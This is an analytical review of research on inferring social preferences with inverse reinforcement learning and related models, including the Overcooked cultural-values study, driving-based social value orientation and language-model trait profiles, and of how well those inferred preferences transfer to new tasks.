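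A small mistake can become serious when large rewards nearly cancel out. In the example of the woman with the elderly neighbour, lowering the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.89 hardly changes the value of the trip under the first reward function. But if walking is worth −895 and helping is worth 1,000, the trip is worth 5 with a factor of 0.90 and −5 with 0.89, so she goes in the first case and stays at home in the second. The theorem covers every possible reward function, including strange ones like this.

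Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found a worst case, in which an arbitrarily small error in the assumed rule produces a huge error in the reward, but they had to build it by altering a person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner observed. Under milder conditions, they proved that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between actual and assumed behaviour

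The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c describes how sharply the choices distinguish one reward from another. The main condition, log-concavity, roughly means that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again.

The experiments fit this bound. In one, ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner tried to infer where the pad was. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred location became steadily more accurate as the learner's assumed rule for how people play came closer to how they really played.

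Skalse and Abate object that squared distance is a poor measure because two reward functions can be close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite ways. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. Both objections matter for a flexible reward function with thousands of parameters, but they matter less when a learner estimates one or two weights in games whose payoffs it knows. In the trust game, if the observer thinks the woman expects 20% back when she expects 25%, the weight needed to explain her choice is 0.17 instead of 0.11. If she expects 40% back and the observer ignores returns altogether, that weight is 0.33 instead of −0.11. In social settings like this, leaving out a motive or a belief causes much larger errors than measuring it imprecisely.

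### Options the person didn't have

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because he doesn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes he saw both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging and high prices. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a similar problem in driving. When people drive over ice they haven't noticed, standard IRL might infer that they find ice rewarding.

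Freedman and colleagues used small grid worlds to simulate a learner that is wrong about which options a person had. When the person's best option was in both the real and the assumed set, assuming too few options did slight harm on average, and assuming too many helped by the same amount. The results were worst when the learner's set included a best option the person didn't have and left out some options the person did have. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the learner's set included the unavailable best option but left out no real ones.

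A learner that is wrong about which options a person had can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a club's renewal form requires a donation of £10, £20 or £50, and a member who would rather give nothing picks £10. A learner that assumes the options were £0, £5 and £10 will infer that she is generous, because £10 would have been the largest donation.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards assuming that a person considered a large set of options, because this makes the worst case less likely. But this isn't always safe. In another of their simulations, a person considered only routes that ended at a goal, while the robot assumed she had also considered others. This difference alone led the robot to learn a badly wrong reward.

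### Judging transfer in advance

An inferred preference should transfer when the same motives can affect the choice in both contexts, the person has similar beliefs about others, and similar norms apply. Researchers can check some of these conditions before anyone has made a choice in the new context.

A developer can start by comparing the rules of the two situations and working out what a selfish person, an altruist and an inequality-averse person would each do in both. If a selfish person would have made the same choices as a generous one in the original context, those choices aren't evidence that someone will be generous in the new one. Results from Blanco and colleagues also suggest that the rules matter. Guilt predicted cooperation better among second movers, who already knew what their partner had done, than among first movers, who had to guess, although the sample was small and the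 difference could be partly due to chance.

A player's beliefs can't be worked out from the rules of the game, but researchers can ask about them or work with a range. If all we know is that a sender expects to get back between 20% and 50%, her decision to send money shows only that her weight on the partner's payoff is above −0.33. A system that keeps this whole range will not treat her generosity in the one-way game as certain. Norms are harder to account for, because a survey can show what people in the new context consider proper, but not how much they would give up to comply.

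No general theoretical guarantee fills these gaps. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper shows that, because the reward is only partially identifiable, no such guarantee is possible when the discount factor or the effects of actions change, even if the learner's rule is correct. Changing only the starting point does no harm. Hong and colleagues note that, without some knowledge of the new environment, nobody can put a bound on how badly a system with a slightly wrong reward will perform.

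Economists predict how people will respond to a policy change by assuming that their preferences stay fixed. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because there were few past tax changes to learn from, the researchers estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict the effects of a lower one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that using the wrong formula for the reward can bias the estimates and invalidate predictions of this kind.

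A small trial in the new context is often the cheapest way to check an inferred preference. With 50 participants, researchers can estimate the share of people who give with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is enough to show that a forecast like the one about the selfish sender is wrong, if most people behave as she does. To find out why a forecast failed, researchers need a second version of the trial that changes only one feature, such as whether the recipient can send money back or whether anyone sees the choice.

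## Has inverse reinforcement learning carried human social values into a new task?

Most of the evidence on IRL so far comes from proofs and simulated people. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to learn a social preference from real people in one task and use it in another. The researchers trained AI agents on the behaviour of two groups of people in a cooking game, then had the agents decide whether to donate money. The agent trained on the more generous group donated more. But the paper doesn't report any human choices in the donation task, so we can't tell whether the agents donated as the people they had learned from would have.

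### Learning from a kitchen

The participants were 300 adults living in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. They played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs on opposite sides of a kitchen have 60 seconds to make onion soup. A soup takes three onions and earns the chef who delivers it 10 points. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk further for them. The left-hand chef can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two sides, but this leaves less time to make soup.

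Participants played the first round on the left. They didn't know that the other chef was a bot, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. Oliveira and colleagues had predicted that Latino participants would share more, based on research that describes Latino culture in the United States as more collectivist.

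The difference is statistically clear but small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.28). The test statistic implies that group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing. A preprint of the same work, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explain only 8%.

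Some of the difference may also come from gender rather than culture. Men shared more than women, and they made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White group. Oliveira and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after controlling for gender, but they trained their agents on the unadjusted behaviour. They describe the gender effect as twice the size of the group effect. If so, the higher share of men in the Latino group would account for at least a third of the raw difference.

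The training data consisted of 2,958 short traces from the first round. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when the participant put it in their own pot or on the bridge. In 476 traces (16%), the onion ended up on the bridge. Oliveira and colleagues trained one agent on the Latino traces and one on the White traces. For comparison, they trained a fully altruistic agent on the sharing traces and a non-altruistic agent on the rest.

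The reward function computed a score from 18 numbers describing the state of the game. Ten gave the chef's orientation and position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove. Four marked progress along the shortest path to the stove with an onion in hand. The last four recorded whether any onions were in the pot, whether one was on the bridge, and whether each chef was holding one.

Oliveira and colleagues used deep maximum-entropy IRL to find the scores. "Maximum-entropy" refers to the softmax rule applied to whole sequences of actions, and "deep" means that a neural network calculates the reward. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary reward function, trains an agent to maximise it, and compares how often the agent and the humans visit each state. It then raises the reward for states the agent visits less often than the humans do, lowers it for states the agent visits more often,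 and repeats the process.

They summarised each result with a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when taking an onion to the bridge / average reward per step when taking it to the pot

The non-altruistic agent had the lowest ratio, followed by the White-trained agent, the Latino-trained agent and the fully altruistic one. Even the non-altruistic agent's ratio was above zero, because some rewarded features, such as holding an onion, occur on both trips. IRL therefore captured the difference between the groups. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that copying each group's behaviour would have captured it too. A reward function should have an advantage over copying when the task changes.

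### Six new kitchens

The first test used six new layouts, made by moving the players, onions and counters, and the agents had no further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the three layouts where sharing took fewer steps.

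The six layouts are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be, because the same two reward functions produced all the ratios. If one function rewards sharing more than the other in the first kitchen, it will probably do so in similar kitchens. No humans played in the new layouts, so the ratios can't show whether people would share much less when the bridge is far away, or just as much because someone is asking for help.

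### Keep or donate

In the second, more ambitious test, one agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. At each of 100 steps, both pay 1 unit in expenses or, one time in five, 2 units. Every six to ten steps, the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the second receives 2. At every step, the first agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit. The first agent's income averages about 1.25 units a step, barely more than its average expenses of 1.2, while the second agent's income averages about 0.25.

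There are no onions in this task, so Oliveira and colleagues translated the features by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", and "other agent has onion" became "the other agent has the resource". They also added a penalty for running out of money. At each step, the agent receives

1 if it has money, or −1 if it has none, plus w if the other agent has money

where w is 0 for the non-altruistic agent, 0.08 for the White-trained agent, 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 1 for the fully altruistic one.

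Suppose that a donation gives the other agent one more step with money, which adds w to the donor's reward, but may also cause the donor to spend one more step with no money, which subtracts 2. Ignoring discounting, the agent should donate if the chance of causing itself that extra step is below w/2, which is 4% for the White-trained agent and 13.5% for the Latino-trained one. The Latino-trained agent can therefore donate in riskier circumstances, and it did donate more often. The agents also tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. An agent that had only memorised movements around a kitchen couldn't have done this, which is an advantage of learning a reward function.

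But the order of the two agents was close to inevitable once the weights were in place. For each agent's best plan, let "own" be the total reward from its own balance and "other" the total time for which the other agent has money, both averaged over chance events. Each agent must do at least as well with its own plan as with the other's:

own(White) + 0.08 × other(White) ≥ own(Latino) + 0.08 × other(Latino)

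own(Latino) + 0.27 × other(Latino) ≥ own(White) + 0.27 × other(White)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives other(Latino) ≥ other(White). Whatever the expenses and salaries, the agent with the higher weight will keep the other agent supplied with money for at least as long as the agent with the lower weight will. Oliveira and colleagues got the same order when they doubled the task's length and changed the probabilities of the expenses, as expected from this argument.

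Only a single difference between the two groups therefore carries over, a number whose meaning depends on how the designers matched features across the two tasks. They could have matched "I have the resource" with "agent has onion", which looks like a closer equivalent than onions in a pot. They could also have carried over the reward for an onion on the bridge, which was higher for the Latino group too. In the kitchen, a reward for giving and a reward for the other chef having an onion would lead to much the same behaviour, so this is a case of partial identifiability. The traces also end when an onion reaches the bridge, so none of them shows the other chef picking up the onion the participant has just given. The weights of 0.08 and 0.27 must rest on less direct evidence about how much people cared whether the other chef had an onion.

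There are good reasons to doubt that people would donate at the rates these weights imply. Participants received a flat $2, so they gave up points but no money by helping. In Wang and Navarro-Martinez's experiments, people gave far less to the same charity when they had earned the money themselves. Oliveira and colleagues suggest running the donation game with Latino and White participants and say that a mismatch would mean the AI is "culturally misaligned". They also cite a study by Lee Cronk in which Maasai men played the trust game differently when he framed it as a local gift-giving tradition.

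Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's announcement that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there. Even if the group difference carried over perfectly, developers could infer little from it about a particular user. The preprint gives a standardised difference of 0.40. If sharing follows a bell curve, a random Latino participant would share more than a random White participant only about 61% of the time.

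### Help changed the participants

The experiment also showed that the behaviour from which a reward is learned can change quickly. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen. Half of them, chosen at random, had a partner who gave them onions, and the rest had a partner who never did. In the third round, back on the easier side, those who had received help shared roughly twice as many onions per soup as in the first round. The others shared about as much as before.

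Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents only on the first round. Within minutes, the learned reward no longer matched the behavior of half the participants, and none of the 18 features records whether the other chef has been helpful. An agent trained on those same participants' third round would probably have learned a much higher weight on helping. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in the first round. A system meant to carry a group's values elsewhere would need to learn how people respond to being helped as well as how much they help strangers.

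### Reading generosity from driving

An earlier project inferred social preferences from behaviour on the road. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated drivers' social value orientation, which they express as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

An angle of 0° is purely selfish, 45° gives both drivers equal weight, 90° is purely altruistic, and −45° is competitive. Dividing the formula by cos φ gives the altruism formula used earlier, with tan φ as the weight on the other person. Anna, who values a stranger's pound at 0.4 of her own, would have an angle of about 22°.

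Schwarting and colleagues used IRL to learn what drivers want in general, such as comfort and progress. They then estimated each driver's angle by finding the angle whose predicted path best matched the car's movements. They tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The table compares their predictions with a baseline in which each driver treats other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

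| Model of the drivers | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, but responding to each other | 5% | 3% |
| One fixed angle per driver in each merge | 18% | 9% |
| Angle updated during the merge | 25% | 13% |

The gain is useful for a self-driving car that has to decide whether another driver will let it in, but it was shown only within driving, since the rewards and the test merges come from the same dataset. Part of the gain comes from letting a driver's preferences change within seconds. In one merge, the driver behind looks selfish at first, becomes more prosocial while dropping back to leave a gap, and looks selfish again after closing it.

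Social value orientation angles measured from choices about money are much steadier than those estimated from driving. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, followed 495 people for six months and found correlations of at least 0.66 between monthly measurements. The driving estimate probably reflects both the driver's preferences and what the traffic allows. Merging drivers also looked more competitive than those already in the lane, although the same person will be in each position on different days. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, note that researchers using natural traffic data can't control the cars' positions and speeds at the start of an interaction, so a driver who leaves a gap may be kind or may just have been further back.

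A brief search found no study that compares the social value orientation inferred from people's driving with the same people's choices in money games. The closest, *Social values behind the wheel* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026), examines how this orientation shapes speeding among drivers in Europe. According to *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023), driving research also lacked a measure of social preference that works across traffic scenarios, so transfer within driving is also an open problem.

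The comparison probably won't show a very high correlation. *How situational affordances help differentiate among prosociality, individualism and competition* reports that even two standard measures of social value orientation agree only moderately, based on data from 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions.

### Learning several values at once

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn how people weigh several named values. They first learn what each value means in a setting from comparisons, such as which of two routes is more sustainable. They then use IRL to find the weights on these values that best explain an agent's behaviour. This method could replace part of the hand translation in the donation task, because each new setting would have its own learned definition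 of, say, helping, while a person's weight on helping stayed the same.

The method has so far been tested only on simulated agents. It recovered the weights agents placed on different values almost perfectly in a firefighting task, but not in a road network based on Shanghai. One simulated driver put a weight of 0.67 on saving time, 0.33 on comfort and 0 on saving fuel, but the method inferred 0.45, 0.41 and 0.15. Both sets of weights produce the same routes because fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel.

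The error would matter in a city where a faster route can use more fuel. Suppose one route saves a unit of time but burns four more units of fuel, with equal comfort. The real driver gains 0.67 by taking it, but the learned weights give it a value of 0.45 − 4 × 0.15, or −0.15, so the system would send the driver by the slower route. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave context-dependent weights and tests with real sequences of decisions to future work.

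A companion study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), looked for groups of simulated agents with similar values and compared several learning methods. In the firefighting task, two of the methods predicted which of two action sequences an agent would prefer almost equally well, getting 91.5% and 92.2% of new comparisons right. But when the researchers used the learned rewards to choose actions, the first method's plans fell up to 45 points short of the best ones, while the second's fell less than 1 point short. The first method learned from a fixed set of comparisons, while the second also used comparisons of behaviour that its own plans produced, which gave it a chance to correct rewards that led to bad plans. A reward that predicts people's judgements well can still lead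 to poor plans, so researchers need to test how well learned rewards transfer to both prediction and planning.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) uses data from real people, 388 Swiss train travellers who each made nine choices between two routes. When allowed to form up to three groups, the method put about 262 of them in a group that mainly valued comfort. The choices all come from a single context, and a preference for comfortable trains isn't a social preference.

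### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would have the same people play the cooking game and then the donation game. Researchers would learn a reward function for each person from the cooking game and publish a prediction of each person's choices before the donation game. They would also have to publish how they convert onions to money, the value they assume for money and the amount of noise, because otherwise they could adjust these until the predictions fitted.

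One round of cooking isn't enough to learn an individual's reward. Participants in the original experiment produced about ten traces each. If someone shares 16% of the time, ten independent choices give an estimate with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Nine rounds would reduce it to about 4. The bot should behave the same way throughout, so that nobody's generosity changes because of unexpected help. The donation game should use real money and come a few weeks later, so that people are less likely to give simply to be consistent. Playing it twice would show how predictable each person's donations are.

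The predictions then need something to beat.

| Competing prediction | What it uses | What it would mean to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| One average reward function for everyone in the group | The group's cooking and the rules of the donation game | Differences between individuals carry over |
| A formula based on how often each person shared onions | Each person's sharing rate, and a pilot group who played both games | IRL adds something to a simple generosity score |
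| The average donation at each pair of balances | The pilot group's donations | The learned rewards are worth more than a small trial in the new task |

The group-average reward is the most important of these. Like the individual rewards, it predicts that people will donate less when they are nearly out of money, so if the individual rewards predict better, the improvement must come from information about the particular person. The simple generosity score matters because, in simulations by Villin and colleagues, a reward learned in one environment did worse in new ones than copying the demonstrator's behaviour.

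The researchers should score predictions of the average donation separately from predictions of who gives more, since Blanco and colleagues found that a model can predict aggregate behaviour well but individual behaviour poorly. If the true correlation between predicted and actual donations is 0.2, about 200 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it is 0.14, the average correlation between behaviour in games and in the field, the same chance would require about 400.

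The same experiment could test the cultural claim if it recruited Latino and White participants with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The weights of 0.27 and 0.08 already predict how often each group should donate at every combination of balances. If Latino participants donate more often than White participants, but both groups donate far less often than predicted, the order of the groups will have carried over without the learned values.

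## Do models with several motives predict new choices better?

The AI agents in the cooking study carried a single number into the donation task: how much they valued the other agent having money. Most people have more than one social motive, and adding motives to a model nearly always helps it fit the choices it learned from. There is much less evidence that extra motives improve predictions in a new game, and in a recent test with 1,734 people, adding traits made those predictions slightly worse on average.

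When researchers call a richer model "better", they can mean three different things:

- **Fit.** The model comes closer to the choices that researchers used to estimate it.
- **Same-game prediction.** The model comes closer to new choices in the same game.
- **Transfer.** The model comes closer to choices in a held-out game, which played no part in the estimation.

### Why a better fit may not transfer

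Adding a parameter to a formula can't make its best fit worse, because setting the parameter to zero gives back the simpler formula. Some of the improvement in fit may come from fitting noise, known as overfitting. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, which Liang (2025) describes in the review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. Researchers split the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. This reveals overfitting, but if all ten parts come from one game, it tests only prediction within that game.

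Manning and Horton (2026) illustrate the difference in *General Social Agents* with an imaginary $20 dictator game in which eight people give $6, $6, $7, $7, $8, $8, $9 and $9. The rule "give a random amount between $6 and $9" would pass cross-validation on these data, but following it in a $5 game would mean giving more than one has. The rule "give between 30% and 45%" fits the $20 game equally well and still makes sense in the $5 game.

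A model with several motives can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose we give Anna, who divided £10 with a stranger earlier, both an altruism weight w and a guilt parameter β. Keeping one more pound is then worth 1 − w − 2β to her. Her choices show that this equals 0.6, so w + 2β = 0.4, but they reveal nothing else about the two numbers. Now she chooses between £10 for herself and £4 for the other person, or £9 and £7. The second option is better for her by

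3w + 4β − 1 = 0.2 − 2β

This is 0.2 if she is purely altruistic and −0.2 if she feels only guilt. The two-motive model fits the first game no better than a model with either motive alone, and it can't predict which option she will prefer in the second. But it does show that the answer is uncertain, whereas a one-motive model would give a definite answer that might be wrong.

### A factor needs a rule for the new game

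Factor analyses of economic games find separate tendencies to give and to punish, but a factor score isn't enough to predict a choice in a new game. Suppose a woman is one standard deviation above average on the giving factor. To forecast her gift in a new game, we need the average gift in that game, the standard deviation of gifts, and the game's loading on the factor. If these are £3, £2 and 0.5, the forecast is £3 + 0.5 × £2 = £4. We have to estimate all three numbers from people who have already played the new game, unless we have a rule for how the factor affects gifts there.

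A utility function contains such a rule, because it can score any option whose payoffs we know. It can't account for anything missing from the formula, such as whether someone is watching. Oliveira and colleagues wrote their rule by hand when they matched onions to money. A newer approach uses a language model to supply the rule.

### Trait profiles for a language model

*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes a person with a short profile, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". The researchers give the profile and a game's instructions to GPT-4.1, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, and record ten choices. Because both are in plain language, the model can use the same profile to choose in any game that someone can describe.

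A full profile combines five traits (altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust), each at one of five levels, so there are 5⁵, or 3,125, possible profiles. The human choices came from MobLab, an online platform for running economic games in class. The analysis of individuals covered 1,734 people who had played at least five of ten game roles. The roles included the dictator, both sides of the ultimatum and trust games, and some that have little to do with generosity. In the bomb game, for example, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a point for each, but loses everything if an opened box contains a bomb.

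For each person, the researchers looked for the profile whose choices were closest to that person's. Without any profile, GPT-4.1 missed the typical person's choices by an average of 28.8% of the range of possible choices. The best one-trait profiles reduced this to 13.2%. Most of the improvement came with the first three traits, and four did slightly better than five. For 448 people, about a quarter of the sample, no profile came within 10%.

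A better fit doesn't show that the traits describe real motives. Jackson and colleagues also tried irrelevant traits, such as how much milk a person takes in coffee, and even one of these improved the fit substantially. Changing the trait's level made GPT-4.1's choices vary, which gave the search more candidates. The economic traits did fit better than the irrelevant ones, so the words had some effect. But a search through thousands of profiles for one that matches five to eight choices will often find a close match by luck.

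The researchers then tested transfer by leaving out one game at a time, choosing each person's profile using only the other games, and having GPT-4.1 play the missing game with that profile. They compared the results with a machine-learning model that had an important advantage because it had learned from other people how choices in the remaining games relate to choices in the missing one. The profiles' average error was 1.11 times that of this benchmark. Predicting with a randomly drawn person's choice gave 1.43 times the benchmark's error, and predicting with a random number gave 1.73 times. Profiles with one or two traits predicted best in seven of the ten game roles.

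### How good is an error of 1.11?

1.11 is too favourable, because the researchers picked the traits after seeing the results. For each number of traits, they found the set with the lowest error in the held-out games. Then, for each game, they used whichever number of traits had done best there. Nobody could do this for a game whose results are unknown. They also report results for one set of traits used in all the games. The table shows the errors for several roles, again as multiples of the benchmark's error.

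| Traits in the profile | All ten roles | Dictator | Ultimatum responder | Trust game sender | Bomb game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic sophistication | 1.24 | 1.06 | 1.83 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| Altruism, fairness | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.53 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| Altruism, fairness, trust | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.07 |
| Altruism, fairness, trust, strategic sophistication | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
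| All five | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.68 |
| None (a random person's choice) | 1.43 | 1.29 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |

With a fixed set of traits, the average error was between 1.24 and 1.35. The profiles with all five traits did worst, and they were the only ones that involved no selection, since there is just one way to include all five. The best traits for fit also differed from the best traits for transfer. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust best reproduced the distribution of choices within each game, but altruism, fairness and trust best predicted individuals' held-out choices.

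Adding traits improved predictions in some games and worsened them in others. Predictions for ultimatum responders improved a great deal as the profile grew from one trait to four. In the bomb game, adding risk aversion to the other four traits raised the error from 1.35 to 1.68, even though risk aversion should matter most there. This is probably because GPT-4.1's choice in the bomb game depends heavily on the risk-aversion level, which can be estimated only poorly from the other games, so including it adds more error than information.

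The profile with only altruism and fairness beat the benchmark in the bomb game, with an error of 0.97. Altruism had little effect on how many boxes GPT-4.1 opened, so these profiles may have produced nearly the same prediction for everyone. Jackson and colleagues did not test how well a constant prediction, such as the median choice in each game, would do.

A random person's choice is a weak baseline because it varies randomly from one prediction to the next. If choices followed a bell curve, its average error would be √2 times that of always predicting the median. The median's error would then be 1.43/√2, or 1.01 times the benchmark's, which is better than any of the profiles. Real choices bunch at round numbers and equal splits, so this estimate is rough. A looser estimate avoids assuming a bell curve by using the fact that the average distance from the median cannot exceed the standard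 deviation. Based on the standard deviations reported for each game, the median's error is at most about 1.3 times the benchmark's, assuming that people who played many games vary about as much as everyone else. So the full five-trait profiles probably did worse than predicting the same choice for everyone.

The choice of baseline changes how impressive the result looks. Liang describes a measure called completeness, the share of the gap between a naive prediction and the best achievable one that a model closes. If a random person's choice is the naive prediction and the machine-learning benchmark stands in for the best, the error of 1.11 gives

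(1.43 − 1.11) / (1.43 − 1.00) = 74%

The best fixed set of traits closes 44% of the gap, while using all five closes 19%. If the naive prediction is a median with an error of 1.01, the profiles close none of the gap.

Unlike a median, trait profiles can produce a forecast before anyone has played the new game. Researchers could test how much that forecast depends on knowing the individual by giving GPT-4.1 the same average profile for everyone and comparing its errors with those it makes using individual profiles.

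The data also limit what the test can show. Most of the players were university students in class, many weren't playing for money, and each made only one choice per game. Students who have just had a lecture on game theory may try to give the right answer instead of doing what they would do with real money, though Jackson and colleagues cite an earlier study that found MobLab results broadly consistent with laboratory experiments. Although the games being predicted were new to each person's profile, GPT-4.1's training data probably included a great deal about these classic games, so part of the accuracy may come from the model's general knowledge of how people play.

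### Predicting groups in games that nobody had played

Manning and Horton avoided most of this problem by inventing games. They started with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who doesn't think ahead asks for 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on.

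Researchers wrote ten instructions for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, most of which told it how many steps ahead to think. They then found the mixture of instructions that best reproduced the choices of 108 students. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's choices and the students' was 2.7 without instructions and 0.3 with this mixture. Another set of agents, each told to always pick a particular number, reproduced the students' choices perfectly.

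Two variants of the game with different payoffs showed which agents could generalize. The mixture of reasoning levels had divergences of 0.15 and 0.28, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for GPT-4o without instructions. The agents with fixed numbers did worse than this baseline in both variants because their choices stayed the same when the payoffs changed.

The mixture also predicted new people's choices in four newly invented games, where it reduced the divergence by 53% to 73%. In the largest test, the researchers defined a family of 883,320 games with different ranges, bonuses and rules, and drew 1,500 at random. The agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without instructions, 1.48 times as much as a standard model of how many steps ahead people think, and 1.38 times as much as an equilibrium in which every player responds perfectly to the others.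 Because the games were a random sample, the average advantage should hold across the whole family, though not necessarily outside it.

These games mainly test strategic reasoning. To study social preferences, Manning and Horton gave language model agents instructions that included numerical traits, which they tuned using earlier allocation games, in which people decide how to divide money. In a preregistered experiment with new participants, these agents predicted choices in new settings substantially better than the same model without such instructions. This is evidence that a few well-chosen motives can transfer to new settings.

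All of these results concern how a group's choices are distributed. In the strategic games, the best mixture gave 47% of the agents one instruction and 34% another, but it didn't link any instruction to a real person. Each participant in the new strategic experiments played only one game, so we can't tell from the data whether the method would predict the same person's choice in another. As in Blanco and colleagues' experiment, the method could be right about the group's choices even if its predictions for individuals are wrong.

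### Structure matters more when the situation changes

A language model is one way to get from motives to choices in a new setting, and an economic formula is another. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, compared economic formulas with flexible machine-learning methods that make no assumptions about motives, often called black boxes. They fitted each model in one domain and measured its error in another, which they call the transfer error. Some domains are harder to predict than others, so they also adjusted for this:

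normalised transfer error = error in the new domain / lowest error of any of the models when fitted to the new domain itself

A value of 1 means that a model from elsewhere predicts as well as the best model fitted to the new domain.

The data came from 44 groups of people who had stated the sure amount of money they considered equal in value to a gamble. Prospect theory, one of the economic models, has four parameters and allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. Within a group, the two black-box methods were more accurate than both prospect theory and the simpler expected-utility model in 38 of the 44 cases. On average, prospect theory's error was only 6% higher than that of a random forest, one of the black boxes.

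The models ranked differently when the researchers fitted them to one group and used them to predict another. Both prospect theory and the random forest often transferred well, but the random forest sometimes predicted badly. The middle 90% of normalised transfer errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

The black boxes did worse when the gambles changed. In 30 of the groups, people had valued almost exactly the same gambles, and among these groups the economic models and the black boxes had nearly identical transfer errors, so differences between groups of people weren't the main cause.

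Suppose people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. An expected-utility formula can fit this, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for every gamble. If a new group values the same gamble at $4, both models are wrong by $1. But for a new gamble that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, the formula predicts almost $11, while the tree still predicts $3.

A different economic game also changes the situation, so a value-learning system should benefit from a formula or theory for how the new payoffs matter. Data from more contexts can replace some of that theory. When Andrews and colleagues trained the models on three groups instead of one, the black-box models still did worse, but by a smaller margin. Their results concern averages for groups choosing between gambles, so they don't show that a utility function will predict an individual's generosity.

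### Counting parameters can mislead

It would be easy to conclude that a model with fewer parameters will transfer better, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to how flexible a model is. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, measures flexibility directly:

complexity = log of the sum, over all possible datasets, of the highest probability the model can give each one

A model that could fit almost any result has high complexity, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. Cueva compared two models of risky choice with two parameters each. For one set of 50 gambles, their complexities were 1.88 and 5.12. When he simulated choices from the less flexible model, two standard criteria that penalise each extra parameter identified the right model only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Cross-validation identified it 68% of the time, and the complexity measure 99%.

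Cueva also applied the measure to social preferences, using an experiment by Miettinen and colleagues in which 96 people played a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each person chose one of eight possible plans, which specified what to do as first mover, how to respond to cooperation and how to respond to defection. The last column of the table shows how much a version of the model that allows for mistakes shortens the description of the data, compared with treating all eight plans as equally likely.

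| Model | Parameters | Plans it allows | People whose plan it allows | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 0 | 1 | 13 | −5.5% |
| Altruism | 1 | 3 | 21 | −24.4% |
| Kantian morality | 1 | 3 | 53 | 10.7% |
| Inequality aversion | 2 | 3 | 48 | −4.0% |
| Altruism that depends on who is ahead | 2 | 4 | 54 | 0.2% |

Inequality aversion has twice as many parameters as altruism but allows the same number of plans. The most flexible model accounts for just one more person than Kantian morality, in which people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. That one person isn't enough to justify the extra flexibility. The Kantian model succeeds because its three plans happen to be popular ones, especially the plan of 33 people who cooperate first, return cooperation and punish defection with defection. (The calculation assumes that everyone knew how often second movers cooperate.)

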